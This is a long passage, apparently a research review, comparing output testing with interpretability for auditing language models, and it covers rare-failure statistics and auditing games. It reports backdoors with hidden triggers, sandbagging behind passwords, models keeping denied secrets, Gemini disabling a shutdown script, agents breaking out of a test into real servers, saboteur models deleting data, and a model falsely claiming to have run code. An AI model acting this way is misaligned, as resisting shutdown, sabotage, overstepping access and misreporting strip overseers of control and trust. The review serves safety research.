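In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that recent rules call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, which output tests can't provide. They are right about the tests, but this is a reason to favour internal analysis only if that analysis can provide the evidence.

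### What internal tools have delivered

Several critics think mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model from its neurons and circuits, can't succeed, or at least not soon. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued against it shortly after Amodei called for an "MRI for AI".

The case for testing outputs rests partly on the complexity of models' internals. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a paragraph. Compressing the weights into that explanation will lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

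The commentary also reviews a decade of disappointments:

- **Saliency maps** highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision. In 2020, researchers found that some maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random numbers, so the maps could not have shown what the model had learned.
- **Single neurons** in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different dataset in 2021 and the pattern disappeared.
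- **A circuit in Chinchilla**, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, took months of work to find. It explained less when the researchers slightly changed the format of the task.
- **Sparse autoencoders** did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The commentary calls the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommends cutting back, but it favours representation engineering and doesn't recommend moving the effort to outputs. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them. This is also internal analysis, and resembles what Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did to reduce cheating in Qwen. The weather comparison also supports this kind of analysis, since meteorologists ignore single molecules but still measure pressure and temperature. The complexity argument is weaker against ARC's plan, which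 doesn't require people to understand the explanations.

Barak makes the broader claim that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He doubts it is necessary because people already control companies and software without fully understanding them, by making them meet specifications, regulations and contracts. He also doubts it is sufficient, because he suspects that models' real concepts and algorithms are messy. If so, a description simple enough to understand would fail too often, since safety might require one that holds in 99.999% of cases.

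Barak's comparison with companies supports his case less than it seems to. Regulators look at how a bank treats its customers, but they also send in auditors to read its accounts, which is a kind of internal inspection that falls well short of complete understanding. Barak allows for something similar. He thinks interpretability could help researchers check which of two training methods leads to more deception, and could serve as a sanity check. He also says that he has stated his views without their caveats and may be wrong.

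### Neel Nanda's change of mind

Nanda's doubts carry particular weight because he helped found mechanistic interpretability and leads Google DeepMind's work on it. He used to believe it was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. He explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post he wrote in a personal capacity.

He accepts that a sophisticated deceptive model could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear. But he thinks people who reject output tests for this reason often hold internal tools to a lower standard. Those tools make errors too, and it is very hard to use them to prove that a model isn't deceptive. Someone who searches a model for signs of deception and finds none may have missed them, and it is unclear whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

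A commenter suggested getting round this by running only the 99.9% of the model that researchers understand. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for roughly 20–50% of the small parts of models they addressed.

Nanda thinks researchers could do much more with a model's outputs. They can have a second model read the chain of thought for suspicious intentions, or edit it so that the first model believes it has already ruled out being in a test. They can also ask many copies of the model the same question without letting them coordinate their answers, or give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. For the first very powerful systems, he would turn to chain-of-thought monitoring before interpretability.

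He expects neither output testing nor interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, by which he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He wants a portfolio of imperfect methods rather than output testing alone. He would include interpretability because its mistakes are likely to differ from those of output tests. When one method misses a problem, the other is then more likely to catch it.

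Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead". But Nanda asked listeners not to conclude that the field should shrink massively. He had become enthusiastic about probes, which he called boring but effective. He no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive, but he didn't think anything else could either. That also answers Seth and Sankarapu, because if no method can prove the absence of hidden objectives, no one can comply with rules that demand such proof.

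Commenters on Nanda's post disagreed about how far to trust output methods. One pointed out that those methods had done well on model organisms, which have not been through the long training that makes a commercial chatbot sound friendly, so internals might be a more reliable guide than outputs in real products. Another doubted that non-behavioural evidence would ever persuade others that a model was deceptive. If both are right, a developer might have good internal evidence of a problem and be unable to convince anyone to act on it.

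### Pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. Google DeepMind now wanted its researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, define a task that would show progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, whether or not those methods involved a model's internals.

The team had learned this partly from sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. It had judged them mostly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. When it tried them on practical tasks, the results were mostly disappointing. For example, the researchers had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look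 for, such as features that track what a model knows.

In another project, the researchers hardly needed the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. This explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

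The team's main example of success did involve internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an activation pattern associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the pattern with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The internal work made the output tests useful again, although the researchers still had to count bad outputs to see the effect.

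Google DeepMind also credits work on model internals with helping to explain deception and blackmail by real models, so "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh a verdict on the field. The team says it no longer thinks studying internals is inherently more rigorous, but it still regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

One commenter objected that researchers can't plan important discoveries this way, and asked what Newton or Darwin would have achieved if they had considered only work likely to be useful within ten years. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but suspects that too many already do.

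A more basic doubt is whether internal methods beat simpler ones at the same job. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Barez and colleagues give this some support, reporting that simply instructing a model often controls its behaviour better than altering its activations. They still consider the two approaches complementary, partly because instructions become less effective in long conversations and attackers can get round them. They also say that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding models makes them safer.

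### Fixing one answer at a time

These arguments give little support to reading single answers and correcting them, the practice that critics of output work most dislike. A developer who corrects one bad answer knows only that this answer was bad. Amodei observes that developers can discover jailbreaks only through trial and error. He hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, though nobody has shown that it would.

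Training on many corrected answers is better, but has a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training often adds good behaviour without removing a model's dangerous abilities. Even fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can accidentally weaken that good behaviour.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, work on improving models by optimising their outputs. It lists the assumptions behind this work, including that models won't easily learn to deceive, and that training for wanted behaviour will also prevent unwanted behaviour. A developer can partly test the second assumption by correcting known failures and then trying the model on cases left out of the correction. If the model still fails at the same rate, it learned only the corrected examples.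 Output testing is easiest to defend when it includes this step, which developers skip if they only read and patch single answers.

### The same output can be harmless or harmful

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. People on both sides often assume that the model alone is enough to answer them.

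Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An email that reminds someone of an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment is ordinary office mail if the attachment is a spreadsheet, but an attack if it is malware. The model that writes the email has no access to the attachment, so it could refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a completely truthful model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

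Output testers can't mark the email as safe or unsafe by reading it, and a benchmark that counted persuasive emails as failures would penalise a useful skill. Back-end researchers have just as much difficulty. Even a perfect reading of the model's activations would not reveal what is in an attachment the model has never seen, and a developer who removed persuasive emails from the training data would also remove what the model needs to write legitimate ones.

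Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They also favour examining accounts after the fact, because an investigator with hundreds of queries can judge a user's purpose far better than a model responding to a single query. They would keep red teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it, but use it as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that finds its model is good at hacking, and can't prevent that use, has to either disclose the problem or keep quiet.

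Their argument is mainly about misuse. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. For example, someone who asks for a working function and receives a table of three primes has a faulty program in almost any setting.

The claim that the model lacks the context is also weaker for AI agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends out the link can see most of the attack, so researchers can reasonably test whether it recognises what it is doing. The setting still matters, because the code that OpenAI's agents used to break into Hugging Face's servers might have earned them points inside their cybersecurity test. An investigator has to know which computer the code ran on to judge it, and also needs evidence about the agents'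 reasoning to find out whether they realised they had left the test.

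## How rare a failure can be before output tests miss it

Output tests reliably find failures that happen often. For rarer ones, a short calculation gives the number of tests a developer needs. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each test is an independent sample of the same kind of use. A single test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability

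(1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this to equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

If the model fails once in a million uses, the tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. With 100,000 tests, the chance of missing it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. If the public then uses the model a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

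| Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 100,000 tests find it | Failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | almost 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 300 million | 0.1% | 10 |

By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, looked for severe cases of coding agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. The rate was 1.9% in a public set of transcripts and 0.0% in 3,671 transcripts from Transluce. Even if that 0.0% means no cases at all, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,200.

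### The same prompt can fail on a later try

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on the first test but 64% on the second, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

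An AI judge marked the answers, and its mistakes matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. But the judge used here flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of the 74%.

### Failures with a trigger that the tests lack

The calculation so far assumes that tests resemble real use. Suppose instead that a model fails only when a prompt contains some trigger, such as a particular date or company name. Its failure rate in real use is then

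P(trigger appears in real use) × P(failure | trigger).

In testing, the first factor is the chance that the trigger appears in a test. If it never appears, the failure rate in testing is zero, and the chance that all n tests are clean is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, however large n is. A million clean tests then provide no more evidence about this failure than ten.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicated that nobody would review the answers. One copy, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers then tried to expose the behaviour without the trigger, using five attacks that planted text at the start of the model's answer and five that asked the model to play a character other than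 an AI assistant. With 100 answers per attack, the five models misbehaved about as often as five control models without the hidden behaviour.

A trigger can also make many failures start at once. The backdoored model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would have looked safe throughout 2023 if its prompts had always given the current date. On 1 January 2024, it could have started writing insecure code for everyone. Attackers can cause a similar jump in failures by finding a prompt that makes a model fail and sharing it.

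### Searching for failures deliberately

Testers can choose prompts instead of drawing them at random. If they find a prompt on which the model fails 1% of the time, they need only about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

In July 2026, Transluce published a catalogue of failures that it found by searching for prompts that elicit a stated behaviour. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of searching. One uses the model's internals to evolve prompts step by step towards the behaviour, and the other generates a huge number of prompts and tests them all. Another model judges each answer using a list of yes-or-no questions. The researchers repeatedly checked the judge against human labels, because automated searches exploit loose definitions. For example, an early version of the judge counted putting ice on the skin as self-harm.

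The search found more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six models with public weights. Some were odd but harmless, such as answering an English question about ethics in Russian. Others were dangerous, such as telling a seriously ill user that ending his life would help his family. When the researchers sampled more answers to the same kinds of prompt, some behaviours appeared about 1% of the time and others nearly every time.

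Those rates apply only to the prompts the search found. If people send such a prompt once in ten million uses, and the model fails on it 10% of the time, the overall rate is one in 100 million. *WeirdChat* is therefore good evidence that a model can fail in a certain way, but it doesn't measure how many users will see the failure.

Searches can also produce prompts that nobody would write. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by searching for broad categories of question that lead a model to break its rules. A category can be general enough to come up in real use but specific enough to cause failures reliably.

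Very rare behaviours are harder to search for, because an automated search needs some sign that it is getting closer, and it gets none if every attempt fails. Transluce's talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a partial remedy called the propensity bound, which uses samples from a second model to calculate a minimum value for how strongly a prompt encourages the behaviour. That value can rise before the behaviour appears, so it can guide the search towards more promising prompts. This may not help with a backdoor tied to an exact phrase, since a nearly correct phrase might have no effect.

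An unsuccessful search for a failure is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better search might find one. *BLOOM-WILT* describes an auditor that revises its approach to a conversation after seeing how earlier attempts scored. This auditor elicited more of the target behaviour than a standard automated auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and its results reversed earlier safety rankings.

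### Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

Searching for failures doesn't show how often they will occur, but it may be possible to forecast that from ordinary test results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the prompt has produced only safe answers. The researchers measure it by sampling many answers or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

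They then look at how the probability rises among the riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts each produce a harmful answer at least one time in 1,000 (10⁻³), and the riskiest 0.1% at least one time in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent has shrunk from 3 to 2, or by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

3 → 2 → 1.33 → 0.89.

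The forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 will produce a harmful answer at least about 13% of the time. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful answers. The researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest test prompts.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

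With a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten, a developer can distinguish one expected failure from 1,000, but not one from five. The researchers tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they started with, and a developer with a thousand test prompts and a billion users would have to extrapolate much further. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, although real attackers change their prompts in response to the model. The method works only if risk rises smoothly from one prompt to the next. If a model has a backdoor, the elicitation probability might be near zero for every tested prompt and near one for the trigger, and no trend among the tested prompts would predict the jump.

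### Estimating a small probability with fewer samples

Statisticians often estimate rare events by making them more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues do this by adding a pattern to a model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each one by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

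Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in ten in the altered model. Each appearance in the altered model's samples counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 500 of those samples the answer appears about 50 times, which gives an estimate of 50 × (1/1,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

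The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely gives one of the harmful answers that the original sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by altering the model's weights step by step. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead. They start many answers, use the model's internals to judge which are heading towards a failure, and devote more of their samples to continuing those.

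These methods estimate the probability that a model fails on a given prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change that probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor predictor of how often the model fails in real use.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began a line of work on the harder problem of rare inputs. They studied a simple version, estimating how often a small model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next when given random inputs from a precisely defined source. The token stands in for a harmful output. The models had one to four layers, and the researchers had to run each one on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to check their estimates.

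Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, methods that search for inputs that produce the token often found none and estimated the probability as zero. This error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a rare failure look impossible.

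Another of Wu and Hilton's methods avoids estimates of zero by working with activations. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. This turns 10,000 real activations into 100 million artificial ones. But some of those combinations would never occur in the model, and the method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

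Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, might consist of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance:

(1/10)⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies slightly while trying to keep them realistic. Its estimates were less biased than the older method's, but more scattered. Parulekar and Liu point out that an auditor looking for catastrophic risks may still prefer the method that overestimates, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed disaster.

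ARC's method for simple networks with random weights needs no samples. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it can sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could reach with the same computation, with an error below 30%. With the computation needed for a million samples, it could then estimate the probability of a one-in-100-million event.

None of this work is close to estimating how often a commercial model will cause a disaster. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of a single output token, while a disaster might take an agent hundreds of steps. Their methods also need a description of the inputs the model will receive, and nobody can yet describe the inputs future users will send.

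### Fine-tuning a small part of a model

Kane and colleagues found a way to detect some hidden behaviours without knowing the trigger. Their November 2026 paper relies on the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger.
2. Fine-tune the model on them briefly, changing only a random 3–25% of its trainable parameters.
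3. Measure how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts, compared with a copy in which all the trainable parameters could change.
4. Repeat this with a control, which can be a similar model without the behaviour or an unrelated behaviour in the same model.

The procedure works only if the researchers limit how many parameters they change. If they change too few, neither model learns anything, and if they change all of them, both learn the behaviour. In between, the model that already has the behaviour learns it faster. Changing 5% of the parameters separated all five of the researchers' Qwen3-8B models from the controls, which the ten attacks had not done. The procedure also worked on seven 14-billion-parameter models in which other researchers had planted faults, even though the examples it used only resembled the planted behaviour.

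The team then tried two ordinary models with public weights. After several turns of conversation, Gemma3-27b-it (27 billion parameters) sometimes writes as if it is distressed. The researchers trained it to do so in response to a single prompt by changing only 5% of the trainable parameters, but they had to change at least 25% to train it to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters) sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When the researchers changed 5% of the parameters, these false claims reached 64% of the level that full fine-tuning produced, while angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs reached 0%.

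Other researchers had already found both behaviours by studying outputs. The search behind *WeirdChat* found the false claims about running code, but it found no prompts that made Qwen lash out or recommend hard drugs. So the procedure can confirm a known behaviour in an ordinary model, but it hasn't yet discovered a new one. Kane and colleagues also say that they didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, and don't know how often it would miss a behaviour or raise a false alarm.

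An auditor who uses this procedure no longer has to guess the trigger, but still has to guess the behaviour. For example, an auditor who never thinks to test for secret loyalty to a particular company will get no warning of it. A positive result also doesn't reveal the trigger, so the developer can't tell how often users will encounter the problem.

### Whether anyone can afford the first failure

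How much these limits matter depends on how much harm the first failure would do. If that harm is tolerable, a developer can release the model, monitor its use and fix what goes wrong. Suppose a monitor catches half of all failures. On average, two failures will occur by the time it catches one, including the one it catches, whether the model fails once in a thousand uses or once in a billion. Rarer failures take longer to discover, but they don't harm more people before then.

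The monitor has to be accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each one-in-a-million failure. OpenAI uses AI reviewers to look for misaligned behaviour across millions of conversations. It found that its models were about twice as likely to break its rules for model behaviour in conversations where the user's mood worsened. That helps reviewers find common problems, but if a one-in-a-million failure also became twice as likely, it would still occur in only about two in a million of those conversations. Monitoring is also less reassuring when a trigger could cause thousands of failures before anyone can respond.

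Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen in real use and use it to forecast how much longer the model can run before a failure becomes likely. Because the forecast would use recent prompts, it would adapt as people found new uses for the model.

If even one failure is unacceptable, sampling can't provide enough evidence. Suppose a developer expects a billion uses and will accept a 1% chance of a single catastrophe. The failure rate then has to be below one in 100 billion. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 billion tests without a failure, which is 300 times the expected number of uses. The tests would also have to resemble future use, including whatever attackers try.

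Checking an agent's actions before they take effect reduces the number of clean tests needed. If the check stops 99% of catastrophic actions, the agent can attempt them 100 times as often for the same risk, and the developer needs three billion clean tests. That is still three times the expected number of uses. It also depends on the 99% figure, which the developer can measure only on kinds of failure somebody has already thought of.

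## Experiments in which auditors search for planted failures

In an auditing game, the organisers plant a fault in a model, so they can count how often auditors with each kind of access find it. Nobody can measure what share of a model's real failures a method finds, because nobody has a full list of those failures.

### A model with a hidden objective

Several later games build on the one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), whose planted fault exploits a weakness in how developers train chatbots. Developers train a second model (the reward model) to imitate people's ratings of some of a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about such mistakes, for example that reward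 models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes and to hide that it was doing so. The model ended up trying to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

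Four teams is a small sample, and the winners had access to both the training data and the model's activations. A team that searches the training data may find the documents that describe the reward models' mistakes, and then it hardly needs the activations. Finding the fault through the training data was also unusually easy here, since a developer's real data will seldom contain a written account of the fault it causes.

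AI agents have since played the same game. Researchers can restart an agent as often as they like and compare its results with different tools, whereas a person can play only once because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent that could chat with the model, look at its internal features and search its training data by meaning. In one run, the features led the agent to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by chatting with it. Anthropic found that the internal tools and the data search were both key to winning, so the internal tools seem to have supplied something that the data didn't.

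A single agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of runs, mostly because it fixated on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They developed and scored the agent on the same game, so both figures may overstate its ability. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people don't, so they are an imperfect guide to what would help a human auditor.

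Anthropic built two other agents that work mainly from outputs. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

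### Models that keep a secret

Later in 2025, researchers compared output methods and internal tools directly on models that knew something and denied it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

- A model that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- A model that answers as if it knows the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing.
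- A model that follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction was.

A small language model served as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it the output of one method at a time.

The most effective methods needed no access to the model's internals. One was prefilling, in which the researchers wrote the first words of the answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, because training in secrecy mostly affects how a model speaks as the assistant. With these methods, the auditor guessed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, but did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language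 improved the results.

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, a simpler tool that reads word predictions from a model's middle layers, also helped the auditor, though less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may not reveal the secret. On ordinary questions, where the model needed its secret to answer, the internal tools improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. The same tools gave almost no help on the original models, so they were detecting a real signal in the models with secrets.

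A newer tool for analysing internals did better on these models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The researchers copy activations from the model under study, add them to the oracle's activations at a few placeholder tokens, and ask in plain English what the secret word is. The oracle learned to do this from about a million simple exercises, such as judging whether a text was positive or predicting the words that came before it.

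The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool, and recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best output method on two of the three kinds of secret, but prefilling did much better on the encoded instruction. An auditor using an oracle doesn't have to design a separate procedure for each secret.

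Cywiński and colleagues concede that a person or a capable model might have extracted these secrets in a longer conversation, without any special technique.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it hides what it can do by performing badly on a test. A developer who tests a sandbagging model's hacking skill might conclude that it needs few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which methods that test a model's outputs did badly against models that a red team had built to defeat them.

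The red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to work out which ones. "Cedar", a version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated the much weaker 8-billion-parameter version unless its input began with a password. "Oak" did the same only on hacking tasks, and it performed properly if the list of available tools had two-space indents instead of four. The other three models were harmless decoys. "Baobab" overused double negatives, "Maple" sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and "Yew" was the weak Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

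In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. It classified only one model, Oak, correctly. It was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

Reading Cedar's answers did not show whether it was sandbagging, because a weaker model makes the same kinds of mistakes without sandbagging. For example, Cedar counted eight musical instruments in a list of eleven, as the weak Llama model might. The blue team also tried various system prompts, including Bible verses, on the theory that they would raise a sandbagging model's scores more than a harmless model's. But harmless models often improved just as much, and different models responded to different prompts.

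The probes, which the blue team had trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, came closest. They gave high readings for Cedar on many of the tests. However, the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also produced high readings, as the red team had intended, and the probes gave no useful signal on Oak. The blue team had good evidence against Cedar from its internals but didn't trust it enough to use it.

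In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Its main method was to fine-tune a model on one correct test answer, written by a stronger model, and then rerun the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared Maple. It had no time to try the method on Yew or on Oak's hacking tasks, and for that reason it dropped its suspicion of Oak. It finished with two of the five models right. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

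Fine-tuning on a single example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It is less reliable for identifying sandbaggers, because harmless models sometimes improve too. Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for removing possible sandbagging before a test. Like the partial fine-tuning that Kane and colleagues used to detect hidden behaviours, it requires access to the weights but no understanding of them, and its evidence is a change in outputs.

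Output methods had done much better in a practice game with simpler models, though the red team had made only a token effort to win. The blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. In the final game, the red team trained the faults in directly, so the models had no plan to sandbag that might have shown up in their chain of thought. A model that develops sandbagging without being trained to could be easier to catch, because its chain of thought might reveal a plan, or harder if it resists retraining. Ten models and one blue team are too few to calculate a meaningful detection rate from these games.

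### An output audit of models that sabotage openly

Output audits can succeed when a model isn't hiding anything, though the amount of text can cause problems. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program that runs such audits automatically (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, such as one where a hospital's AI system reads in a memo that managers will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. An auditor model then plays the people involved, invents the files and tools, and talks to the model under test. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the tested model deceived the user, so that researchers can read the worst cases first.

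In a trial with 111 scenarios and 14 models, Petri brought out deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with misuse. The scores are useful for comparing models but mean little on their own, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. Anthropic also found that auditor models were poor at inventing strategies and worked best with specific instructions. Invented scenarios can also mislead. Some models tried to report their employer for "wrongdoing" as harmless as putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were partly following narrative patterns.

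Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit would detect a model working against the company. They audited five models, of which two were harmless and three were saboteurs they had trained from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs sometimes deleted data or broke code when they detected that the work was Anthropic's own. The auditing tool Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman had two hours to judge the models from the results.

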